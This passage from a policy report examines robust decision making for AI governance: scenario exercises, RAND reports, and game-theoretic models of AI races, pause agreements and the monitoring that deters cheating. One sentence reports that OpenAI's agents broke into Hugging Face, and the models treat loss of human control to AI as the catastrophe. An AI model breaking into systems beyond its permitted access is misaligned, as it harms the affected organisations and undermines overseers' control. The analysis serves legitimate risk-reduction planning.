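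Members could also file plans that they have no intention of carrying out, or treat filing as enough preparation. Companies could press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. One partial remedy is to simulate the filed rules together on a computer in thousands of situations, including ones the panel never thought of. Mengesha lists modeling of cascading risks among the registry's uses, and RDM would fit best there.

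### Proposals to simulate AI governance

Some advocates of RDM want to simulate AI governance directly with an agent-based model, in which separate decision makers, called agents, follow their own rules and react to each other. The agents might be governments, AI companies, campaign groups and users.

In the example plan, the analyst chooses how long the delay lasts. In an agent-based model, the length of the delay could instead result from what the agents do. Suppose two governments sign the agreement, and one will leave once it believes that more than 3 percent of the other's computing power is hidden. If its estimate is 1 percent in the first year and rises by one point a year, it leaves at the start of the fourth year. The delay then lasts three years, just long enough for delay-first to finish the safety work. If the estimate rises by two points a year, the government leaves at the start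 of the third year, with a quarter of the work unfinished.

The analyst would then look for futures in which things go badly, choose a few that differ from each other, and have a search program find good policies for each. As in many-objective RDM, the search would keep only Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those for which no other policy is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the example plan, delay-first reaches S = 1.25 with the full delay and 0.25 with none, while hedged reaches 1.0 and 0.5. If the two measures are S with the full delay and S with none, both variants are Pareto-optimal. A third variant that reached 1.0 and 0.25 would not be, because delay-first does better with the full delay and equally well with none. Finally, the analyst would test the surviving policies in tens of thousands of futures.

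This would cover most of the RDM cycle, but nobody has yet built the model. The agents' rules will probably be the hardest part, because there is little evidence about when a government would abandon an AI agreement. The 3 percent rule above is made up. Advocates would also avoid standard economic models such as DICE, which assume perfect foresight and markets in balance, because a sudden jump in AI could break both assumptions. That objection is reasonable, but it leaves the analyst with even less established theory to work from.

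Computing time is a smaller problem. Testing 50 policies in 1,000 futures at five minutes a run would take about 174 days on one processor and less than two days on a hundred.

A more practical 2026 proposal would give AI policy think tanks a shared model that each could adapt, possibly with help from a consultancy. As well as broad strategy, the model would cover detailed decisions, such as which officials a think tank should contact within two days if China blockaded Taiwan, and which prepared policy it should then offer if the party in power were about to change.

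This plan has load-bearing assumptions of its own:

- Think tanks have the time and money to use the model. If they don't, even a good model will have no effect.
- Planners can see signposts early enough. Governments keep military and AI plans secret, so a sign may appear only when it is already time to act.
- There are too many combinations of events for ordinary scenario planning. This seems likely. Three kinds of Chinese action against Taiwan, four possible fates for its chip factories, two Dutch policies on exporting chipmaking machines and three states of the AI race already make 72.

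Sharing a model can also lead think tanks to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five think tanks has a 30 percent chance of overlooking a particular threat. If they work independently, all five overlook it about once in 400 cases (0.3^5). If they all rely on one model with a 30 percent chance of omitting the threat, all five could overlook it in 30 percent of cases. AI companies could also use a public copy of the model to predict what the think tanks will do. Keeping the model private would reduce that risk but make its mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

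### RAND's sorting of policies

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ask how governments should prepare for a range of AI futures, rather than when AGI will arrive. They separate policies that are useful whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only for some arrival dates. The first group includes government expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of AI progress, and forums for international coordination. In the second group, strict near-term safety rules make sense only if AGI arrives soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late.

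They also match the time to act to the subject:

| Policy area | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI system shows a dangerous ability, even if nobody has released it |
| Research, computing and training of specialists | All the time, whatever the forecasts |
| Jobs and retraining | When effects on workers appear, using programmes built in advance |

The researchers sorted the policies by judgment, without running them through a model. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They saw no pattern of bias in the drafts' errors but watched for blind spots that the language models might share.

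A model could test how the policies are sorted. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest forecasts, some of which put human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. A policy in the "always useful" group can therefore fail to help if it isn't ready when AGI arrives. If a government starts an evaluation institute in 2027 and it takes three years to become useful, it does nothing for a system that arrives in 2029. Running each policy against a range of arrival dates and lead times would show which ones are still useful if AGI comes early.

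The same exercise could also test their claim that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that work well in easier ones. The example plan is a counterexample, because its hedged variant, built for a difficult future, does worse than delay-first when the delay is long.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable without a dramatic change in policy, and it is hard to know in advance which milestones will matter or what the right response will be.

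In the terms of dynamic adaptive planning, this prepares only one of the four kinds of response, reassessment. Reassessment avoids committing a government to the wrong action, but it takes time. Early in 2026, their table of indicators listed AI systems as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in areas such as cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A government that started to discuss its options then would have had no response ready. Governments did little after past milestones, which could also be a reason to commit to some responses beforehand.

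Another of their recommendations is very close to RDM. They argue that officials make little use of forecasts partly because a forecast doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome. For example, an official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether a new law would lower it to 10 percent. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how AI progress would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. The answers could fill in a table of strategies against futures, which is where an RDM analysis starts.

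Two other RAND papers from 2026 argue for strategies that don't depend on one forecast. One of them, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping its long-term options open. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win a race or slow one down. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. It has the same aim as RDM, but testing whether it works on any course requires a search for courses on which it fails. One candidate is a future in which a rival gains a decisive lead within months, before the defences are ready.

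Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, uses four intermediate scenarios to examine how different levels of cost from AI accidents could reduce AI's benefits. This is closer to a response curve, because it varies the size of a problem instead of assuming it either happens or doesn't. Jackson also argues that a small advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive one. For example, if one economy grows 4 percent a year and an otherwise equal one grows 3 percent because it loses more to accidents, the more resilient one is about 21 percent larger after twenty years.

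### Day After AGI exercises

RAND also tests how people would respond to an AI crisis through its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which groups spend two hours working through an invented emergency. Girven, who helps run them, counted 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. That is an average of 13 or 14 people per session.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten of these exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and it causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

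Participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI merely helps people make biological weapons or changes the threat completely, and on whether they favored restricting AI models or going after the people who might misuse them. The recommendations also depended on what participants thought would deter an attacker or escalate the crisis, and on how much scientific and commercial progress they would give up for security.

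The exercises are a good way to find load-bearing assumptions. A planner working alone might not notice that a recommendation depends on a view about AI and biology, but this becomes obvious when a dozen people with different views argue about the same crisis. Because all ten groups faced the same crisis, the exercises can't show how the best response would change in a different one. RDM instead tests one strategy in many possible futures.

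Other exercises in the series had similar results. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, participants considered what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company. Their willingness to take risks with US–China stability depended on what they thought a country would gain by being first. An RDM analyst could treat the length of the leader's advantage as uncertain, anywhere from zero to permanent, and look for the length at which the recommended policy changes. In the example plan, the equivalent threshold is two years of delay.

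*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which participants concluded that a successful response depends on what a government has built beforehand. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan. The extra research teams in the example plan also needed lead time.

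### The UK government's five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023, and government departments have used them to test policies. Its new edition is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

For the first edition, more than 70 experts helped identify five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how well countries cooperate. The office chose two extreme outcomes for each, which made 2^5 = 32 combinations. It removed 19 as implausible or inconsistent, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote. The new edition uses six uncertainties on a five-point scale, which allows 5^6 = 15,625 combinations, but it again has five scenarios.

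| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Security | International cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Strong | Moderate |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Weak | Weak |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Strong | Strong |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Strong | Weak |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Weak | Weak |

The office leaves UK policy out of the scenarios so that a department can add its own policy to each one and see what happens. In XLRM terms, this keeps the uncertainties (X) separate from the levers (L). The office also gives no probabilities for the scenarios, so departments don't have to agree on any before they start.

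Five scenarios are too few to show which uncertainty causes a failure. Suppose a policy fails only in Take-Off. It passes in Open Frontier, so weak security and weak cooperation aren't enough to make it fail. Fast progress might make it fail on its own, or only when cooperation is also weak. A sixth scenario with fast progress, weak security and strong cooperation would help distinguish these possibilities, which is important for anyone considering an international agreement like Plan A.

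In the vote, the experts also discarded eight of the 13 combinations that had passed the plausibility test, keeping the five they found most diverse and informative. That makes sense for a workshop, since a team of officials can't discuss 13 futures in an afternoon. If the department had a model of its policy, a computer could test the policy against all 13, or against all 15,625 possible combinations.

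The office wants departments to use the scenarios as a shared baseline. That makes their plans easier to compare, but a future missing from the five scenarios is likely to be missing from every department's plan. A shared model for think tanks has the same drawback.

### Writing one future in detail

In the AI Futures Project's scenario scrutiny method, someone with a policy proposal writes a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether each country and company is acting in its own interest. The project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* lists weaknesses this can reveal. A proposal may appeal to a popular value, such as "democratic" AI development, without explaining how it would work. A strategy of beating China to AGI may not specify what the US would do in the year before China catches up. A law that makes AI companies pay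 for harm may not affect a company that is racing a close rival and internally using an AI it can't fully trust.

The group found a mistake in its own plan this way, through a small version of the RDM cycle. The story that became Plan A originally had the US and China agree to pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. The group then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, which changed what it recommends governments do now.

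The group compares a scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid. A firm that can't produce a blueprint probably shouldn't get the contract, but having one doesn't prove that it should. Similarly, failing scenario scrutiny counts against a policy, but passing shows only that the policy would work in one plausible future.

One reader objected that asking whether everyone is following their incentives could mislead, because leaders often act from pride or impulse instead of their country's interest. The group allows people in a story to depart from their incentives if the writer explains why. A writer could then use an impulsive leader to make almost any plan succeed or fail, so reviewers should look hardest at those parts of the story.

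The group also lists four costs of the method:

- Readers can get stuck on details, because a story doesn't show which parts the writer is sure about or which ones matter.
- A story takes longer to read than a list of principles.
- Writing a detailed story can make the writer more confident without removing the confusion.
- The writer can become too attached to one future. People tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it.

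### A few written futures or thousands of computed ones

The best reason to prefer written scenarios is that nobody has a tested model of how governments and AI companies behave. Running a wrong formula ten thousand times repeats the same mistake, and the large number of runs can make the answer look well supported. For instance, simulating the example plan more times would not show whether the proportional or the threshold rule is right.

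A written scenario can also include factors that a model leaves out, because a model varies only the quantities it has been given. If the AI Futures Project had modeled its pause with just two uncertainties, the length of the agreement and the speed of research, no run would have shown that the technology for checking compliance was missing. Stories are also easier for a minister to remember and argue with than a chart of ten thousand results.

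A narrative scenario follows only one path. If it has ten turning points and the writer has an independent 80 percent chance of being right about each, the whole path has about an 11 percent chance of being right (0.8^10). The AI Futures Project addresses this by writing many scenarios that branch in different places, but ten turning points with two outcomes each make 1,024 possible paths.

Stories are especially weak at showing what happens when a plan is only partly achieved. Suppose the example plan's agreement lasts four years in one story and collapses immediately in another. If research goes as planned, delay-first would be ahead by 0.25 of S in the first story and behind by 0.25 in the second. Neither story would show that the variants tie at two years of delay. Few people would write stories for agreements that last 18, 24 and 30 months, but a computer can run all three cases in less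 than a second.

The two methods work well together. Suppose someone writes out the example plan as a story and finds that the agreement can't begin until inspectors have devices to monitor data centres. Dangerous AI arrives in one year without the agreement, so if the devices take longer than that, there is no delay. The analyst can then add the date when the devices are ready to the uncertainties and rerun the plan. If they are ready within twelve months and everything else goes to plan, S is 1.25 for delay-first and 1.0 for hedged. If they take thirteen months, S falls to 0.25 and 0.5. Writing the story reveals the cause of failure, and the runs show that S drops abruptly after twelve months. The government could then pay for the devices now, or prepare a simpler agreement that human inspectors could check until the devices are ready.

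### How much of RDM each one contains

None of these proposals and exercises has applied all five steps of the RDM cycle to an AI plan. The step most often missing is evaluating strategies in many futures. Without it, an analyst has no runs to search for the conditions that make a plan fail.

| Work | What it does | RDM steps it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model with a policy search | Proposes a simulation of governments, companies and users | All five, as a design | A working model and evidence for the agents' rules |
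| Shared model for think tanks | Proposes software or a consultancy for detailed planning | All five, as a design | A working model and committed users |
| Mengesha | Proposes a registry of if-then plans | Framing, looking for gaps between plans, revision after drills | Runs in many futures |
| Sarma and colleagues | Sort policies by how much they depend on AGI's arrival date | Framing, some trade-offs | Runs to test the sorting |
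| Frelinger and Mueller | Argue for a strategy meant to work on any course to AGI | Framing, a robust aim | A search for futures in which the strategy fails |
| Jackson | Compares AI's net benefits at different levels of accident cost | Framing, evaluation in four scenarios | Many combined uncertainties |
| Shenk and colleagues | Ran one crisis with ten groups | Framing, finding load-bearing judgments, some trade-offs | More than one future per exercise |
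| Government Office for Science | Wrote five scenarios for testing policies | Framing; departments do the evaluation | Enough futures to separate the causes of failure |
| AI Futures Project | Writes a detailed story to test a policy | Finding vulnerabilities, revision | Results for different sizes of shortfall |

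## Mathematical models of AI races and agreements as material for stress tests

Running a plan through thousands of futures requires formulas that turn actions into outcomes. RAND's exercises and the UK government's scenarios have no such formulas, because people supply the reactions. In 2026 economists and philosophers published several models that could provide them. Most solve for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. For a stress test, it matters which assumptions each model varies and which it holds fixed.

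### A game about a moratorium

Critics of a ban on developing superintelligence often argue that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examined this claim with a game in which two states each choose to race or to pause. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- the gap in capability between the two states;
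- the winner's advantage W, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost C of losing control of the AI, as a multiple of the value of winning safely;
- the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

In a simplified version of the game with invented rules, two equal states compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. Each state that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races against one that pauses always wins, and two states that make the same choice are equally likely to win.

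| If the other state | Pausing is worth | Racing is worth | Pausing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| pauses | 0.5 | 0.85 − 0.15C | C is above 2.33 |
| races | −0.15C | 0.36 − 0.28C | C is above 2.83 |

If C is below 2.33, both states race. If it is above 2.83, both pause. Between these limits, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues find these three outcomes and a fourth, in which the leading state pauses while the weaker one races to overtake it. Reducing the winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain. In the simplified version, lowering W to 0.7 lowers the two limits to 1.33 and 1.68.

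They draw the boundaries between the outcomes for a range of capability gaps and costs, which comes close to mapping where a moratorium fails. But they hold the risk from racing at 15 percent, and the boundaries are very sensitive to it. At 5 percent, the limits in the simplified version rise to 9 and 9.5. The game also allows only a full pause or none, so it can't be used to estimate the value of an eighteen-month moratorium.

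### A model of the last stretch before expert-level AI

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has published a more detailed model that includes time. It covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies the model to a regulator who wants to limit both danger and delay.

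A company's computing power K doubles every six months. The company divides it between research that makes AI more capable (share x), safety research (share s) and customers. Three equations describe what follows:

- Capability F runs from 0 to 1 and grows at the rate φ(F) × √(xK). The factor φ is ten times as large at the end as at the start, because better AI speeds up research. Quadrupling the computing power for research doubles its speed.
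- Safety knowledge S grows each month by a × 0.086 × y, where y = 0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05). With the usual 5 percent of computing power on safety, y is 1. With all of it, y is 2.74.
- The hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur, is [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S), where speed is the growth rate of F. The h term is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use, and the k term is the danger of each step to a stronger one.

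Hazard adds up over time, and a total of H means the probability of catastrophe, which here is an irreversible loss of human control, is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed the period lasts 18 months and H is 1.386, so the probability is 75 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's judgments and presents them as a scenario, not as estimates.

The letter a is the productivity of safety research, which nobody knows, and it plays the same role as r in the example plan. Gan defined a = 1 as the productivity at which a particular twelve-month pause lowers the 75 percent to 40 percent.

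#### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

The regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake. It must commit to a policy before it learns the value of *a*.

1. Without safety knowledge, the hazard from merely using the final AI would be 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. S must therefore reach at least ln 57, or 4.05.
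2. With all computing power on safety and a = 1, S grows by 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes 17.2 months.
3. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If a is below 17.2/30 = 0.57, no policy can keep both promises.

This limit is generous, since a company that spent everything on safety would never build the final AI. Gan therefore also finds a policy that works, called learn-then-replay, in which the company spends its first 12 months entirely on safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original development path with an eighth of that power instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

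The final step adds as much danger as using the final AI, which doubles the hazard and raises the knowledge needed to 4.74. At productivity a = 1, the company gains 12 × 0.236 = 2.83 in the first year and 18 × 0.223 = 4.02 afterwards, a total of 6.85. The policy therefore works if a is at least 4.74/6.85 = 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy works.

This is close to an info-gap analysis. If productivity is estimated at a = 1, learn-then-replay can tolerate a 31 percent shortfall, and no policy can tolerate more than 43 percent. This protection requires leaving customers without service for 30 months. If the company spends only the usual 5 percent on safety after the first year, the policy needs a productivity of 1.08, which is above the estimate, so it cannot tolerate any shortfall.

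#### Rules that fail in different ways

Gan also compares rules at lower productivities, which comes closer to a stress test. One rule, called compute floors, reserves 25 percent of computing power for safety, leaves 7.7 percent for capability research, and always delays AI by 12 months. Another slows development whenever the hazard reaches the ceiling. The table shows the probability of catastrophe. Gan rescaled the danger for each row so that full speed always carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

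| Productivity a | Compute floors | Enforced ceiling | Delay under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 65% | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 40% | 82% | 25 months |
| 0.25 | 60% | 95% | 52 months |

The floors lose their benefit gradually as productivity falls, but the ceiling becomes worse than having no rule. When safety research is weak, the company has to slow down so much under the ceiling that dangerous AI stays in use for years, and a low hazard adds up over that time.

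Whether the ceiling raises or lowers the risk depends on the rescaling. If the underlying danger stays the same while productivity falls by half, full speed carries a 94 percent risk, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent. Gan reports both versions, and in both the ceiling takes far longer than the allowed 12 months, so that finding is firmer.

Gan varies the safety technology in ten ways and tries a period of 36 months as well as 18, which lowers the two limits on productivity to 0.50 and 0.59. If safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9, but waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent.

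### How long both countries would keep a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a second country to the model and asks how long two rivals would keep to an agreement. The follower becomes more capable through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. The follower starts six months behind, and copying accounts for 81 percent of its early progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

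If both countries pause but keep building data centres, a secret project that starts later has more computing power and reaches the frozen frontier sooner, although the visible gap has not changed. A project takes 12 months to catch up if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. A later start therefore leaves the other side less time to discover the cheating and respond.

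#### The price of deterrence

Gan then gives each country a payoff for each outcome. Surviving is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4, which the countries split evenly if they both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What a country does | Calculation | Payoff |
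|---|---|---|
| Races in secret while the other pauses | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pauses, and so does the other | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Races, and so does the other | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses while the other races | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, as the average number of findings a month when someone is cheating, and let w be the number of months in which a finding still helps. A cheater gets away with it with probability e^(−mw) and receives 3.2. Otherwise the other country resumes and both get 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

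1 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

which means that m × w must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and the agreement is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for an m above 1.5/27 = 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months. Catching up takes less than that from month 18.9 of the pause, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

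This deterrence is weak. At the lowest monitoring intensity that makes cheating unprofitable, 68 percent of attempts would still succeed. Even if both countries spent the whole gain from the agreement on monitoring at the start, about 51 percent would succeed. Holding the success rate to 10 percent would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. Real governments would probably demand a lower success rate, which would end the agreement sooner or prevent it.

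#### What moves the date

Gan changes the inputs, mostly one at a time.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes two months, and monitoring costs half as much | 25.4 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
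| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
| The leader would control 55 percent after an open race | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research under the agreement | 25.5 |
| The whole period takes 36 months at full speed | 19.1 |

The cost of monitoring matters much more than the length of the period. Every row also depends on the values of 1 and 4 for survival and control, and Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of those values.

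The payoffs assume much lower chances of catastrophe than Gan's own model, which gives an 80 percent chance for a race between the two countries. With the model's figures, a country that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to resume development is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the agreement would fail almost immediately. The month 18.9 result therefore applies to one set of inputs, and planning around it would be a mistake.

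Forethought expects computing power to grow a hundredfold under Plan A from 2033 to 2040, which means doubling roughly every 13 months instead of every six. The limit would then probably come after about three years, short of the five that Plan A's pause is supposed to last. The comparison is rough, because Plan A pauses at a more advanced level than Gan's model does and places data centres where the other side can destroy them. It still suggests that either computing power would have to grow more slowly during the pause or monitoring would have to cost less.

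#### A response curve for the length of the pause

Gan calculates the probability of catastrophe for pauses of different lengths that both countries keep to, with safety research continuing.

| Length of the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

The first year provides about two-thirds of the benefit of a four-year pause, so on these numbers a pause that ends early keeps most of its value. However, the table assumes that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country reaches expert-level AI, perhaps because that country can then protect the rest. If the follower's danger continues until it reaches that level too, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79 percent instead of 7, and the risk with racing is 99 percent. The choice between these assumptions is a structural uncertainty. The table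 also covers only pauses that end on schedule, not ones that a country breaks in secret.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in every case. The game shows when both countries could rationally keep an agreement, but not that they would.

### Races between companies, and a worst-case rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same equations to three companies in one country. Each gains commercially from finishing first but bears only part of the danger it creates. In the model, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower that probability to about 4 percent. Requiring every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, would lower it only to 54 percent.

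Gan chose the strength of the commercial contest so that companies would put half of their computing power into capability research, as the scenario assumes. The model therefore shows how strong competition must be to explain a race at that speed, but does not predict the race. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition produces the assumed behaviour. An analyst who sampled values in those ranges would have to let the companies' speed vary.

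*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, also solves for an equilibrium. According to Gan, two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time, and a disaster would hurt both. They can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.

Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo take an approach closer to maximin. According to Gan, their *Technology Speed Limits* shows that a speed limit that adapts over time gives the best worst-case guarantee across the ways society might learn about a technology's dangers. Warnings might come gradually or all at once, for example, and a regulator would not need to decide which is more likely. The guarantee covers uncertainty about how people learn of the danger, not about how productive safety research is, so a regulator protected against slow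 warnings could still do badly if the research is weak.

### The missing stress test

None of these models combines many uncertainties at once and then searches for the conditions under which a policy fails. Gan's model of ceilings and deadlines is the easiest to use for this, because its equations are complete and it has policies to compare. The uncertainties (X) could be:

| Uncertainty | Range | Reason for the range |
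|---|---|---|
| Safety productivity a | 0.1 to 2 | Gan's own range |
| Months of learning obtained, out of 12 planned | 0 to 12 | The plan may be only partly achieved |
| Early safety knowledge that stays useful | 50 to 100% | Gan's two cases |
| Rise in productivity as AI improves | 1 to 3 times | Gan's two cases |
| Length of the period at full speed | 9 to 36 months | Published forecasts and Gan's slow case |
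| Catastrophe probability at full speed | 5 to 75% | The range Gan considers |
| Time for computing power to double | 6 to 24 months | Gan's range |
| Exponent q on speed in the k term | 1 to 2 | New; Gan fixes it at 1 |

The levers (L) would be learn-then-replay, compute floors, the enforced ceiling and a pause with extra safety research. The analyst would test each lever in, say, 10,000 futures drawn by Latin hypercube sampling, then use PRIM to describe the failures.

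The ceiling should stay at 0.0492 in every future, because a law would contain one number. Gan lowers the ceiling in step with the assumed danger, so the required productivity is the same whether full speed carries a 75 percent risk or a 5 percent risk. If the ceiling stays at 0.0492 and full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the same formulas lower the minimum productivity that any policy needs from 0.57 to 0.35, and the productivity that learn-then-replay needs from 0.69 to 0.46.

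#### A small run of the test

The next table applies Gan's equations to learn-then-replay when the learning period is cut short. After that period, the company follows the original path and puts all its spare computing power into safety. The underlying danger stays fixed, so the risk at full speed is 75 percent at a = 1 and 94 percent at a = 0.5. In the 12-month row, the productivity needed and the result for a = 1 match Gan's reported figures.

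| Months of learning | Productivity needed to stay under the ceiling | Catastrophe probability, a = 1 | Catastrophe probability, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.69 | 2% | 22% |
| 9 | 0.79 | 3% | 30% |
| 6 | 0.91 | 6% | 41% |
| 3 | 1.11 | 13% | 55% |
| 0 | 1.47 | 29% | 73% |

At a = 1 the company stays under the ceiling with six months of learning but exceeds it with three. At a = 0.5 it exceeds the ceiling in every row, even with the full year. A planner who judged the policy only by whether the company keeps its promise would reject it at that productivity, although six months of learning would still cut the probability of catastrophe from 94 to 41 percent. The risk rises gradually, but a pass-or-fail test of the promise doesn't register partial reductions. The proportional and threshold rules likewise gave different results for the example plan.

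The failure threshold should therefore be a probability of catastrophe, and whether the ceiling was broken should be recorded separately. With a limit of 25 percent, the policy fails in the table at a = 1 only if there is no learning period, and at a = 0.5 if the learning period lasts nine months or less. The parties could also try limits of 10 and 50 percent.

#### Letting the model show a harmful pause

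The exponent q is included because Forethought fears that a collapsed deal could be worse than none. In Gan's equations, the danger of a step to stronger AI depends on the size of the step, not on how fast the company takes it. Moving quickly through the levels after a pause is therefore no more dangerous than moving slowly, and it reduces the time spent at each dangerous level. As a result, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Gan notes that this would change if danger rose more than proportionally with speed.

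With q = 2, the danger of each step is proportional to speed. If the company keeps 5 percent of its computing power on safety during the pause and races afterward, each month of delay has two effects. It makes the company's research about 5.8 percent faster, because computing power has grown, and it adds safety knowledge that reduces the danger by about 8.6a percent. The delay therefore makes each step safer only if a is above 5.8/8.6 = 0.67. Below that, a longer pause makes each later step more dangerous, although the company still spends less time at each level.

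## The record in other fields and what does not carry over to AI

Nobody has applied the full RDM cycle to an AI plan, so the evidence of how the method works in practice comes from other fields. Water agencies, coastal planners and the US Congress have all made decisions with its help.

### A water plan in southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells wholesale water in a part of southern California where towns are replacing farms. Its 2005 plan aimed to meet growing demand by using 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, and it did not consider climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND researchers began to test the plan in 2007.

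Analysts tested the water agency's plan in 200 futures, varying the climate, the agency's success in meeting its recycling and groundwater goals, the price of imported water and the use of water-saving technology. The agency defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20 percent above the best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

Scenario discovery traced the failures to three conditions out of six uncertain quantities:

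- rainfall drops by 10 percent or more;
- the amount of rain that soaks into the region's aquifers drops by 3 percent or more;
- climate change affects imported water more than expected.

The plan became very expensive only when all three happened together, so an analyst who had tested them one at a time would have approved it.

The researchers then tried an adaptive version. Every five years the agency would compare expected supply with expected demand and act if the gap had grown beyond a set limit. This rule accounted for most of the eventual improvement, cutting failures from about 120 to about 30 without changing anything the agency would do at the start. The agency chose the adaptive version with some extra early work on recycling and on storing surplus water for dry years, which brought failures down to 25.

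Uncertain Futures, a collection of case studies, adds that the team held four workshops with the agency and also found the opposite failure, in which the region paid for more water than it needed in wet futures where recycling went well.

Lempert and his co-authors report that the new plan won support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change. They developed the method, so they are not neutral judges of it, but the claim is plausible because nobody had to accept a climate forecast to see which conditions would hurt the plan. The weakest part of the study was the cost comparison, because the researchers had no good cost data for the extra measures and could only rank them by how hard they would be to carry out.

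### The Colorado River

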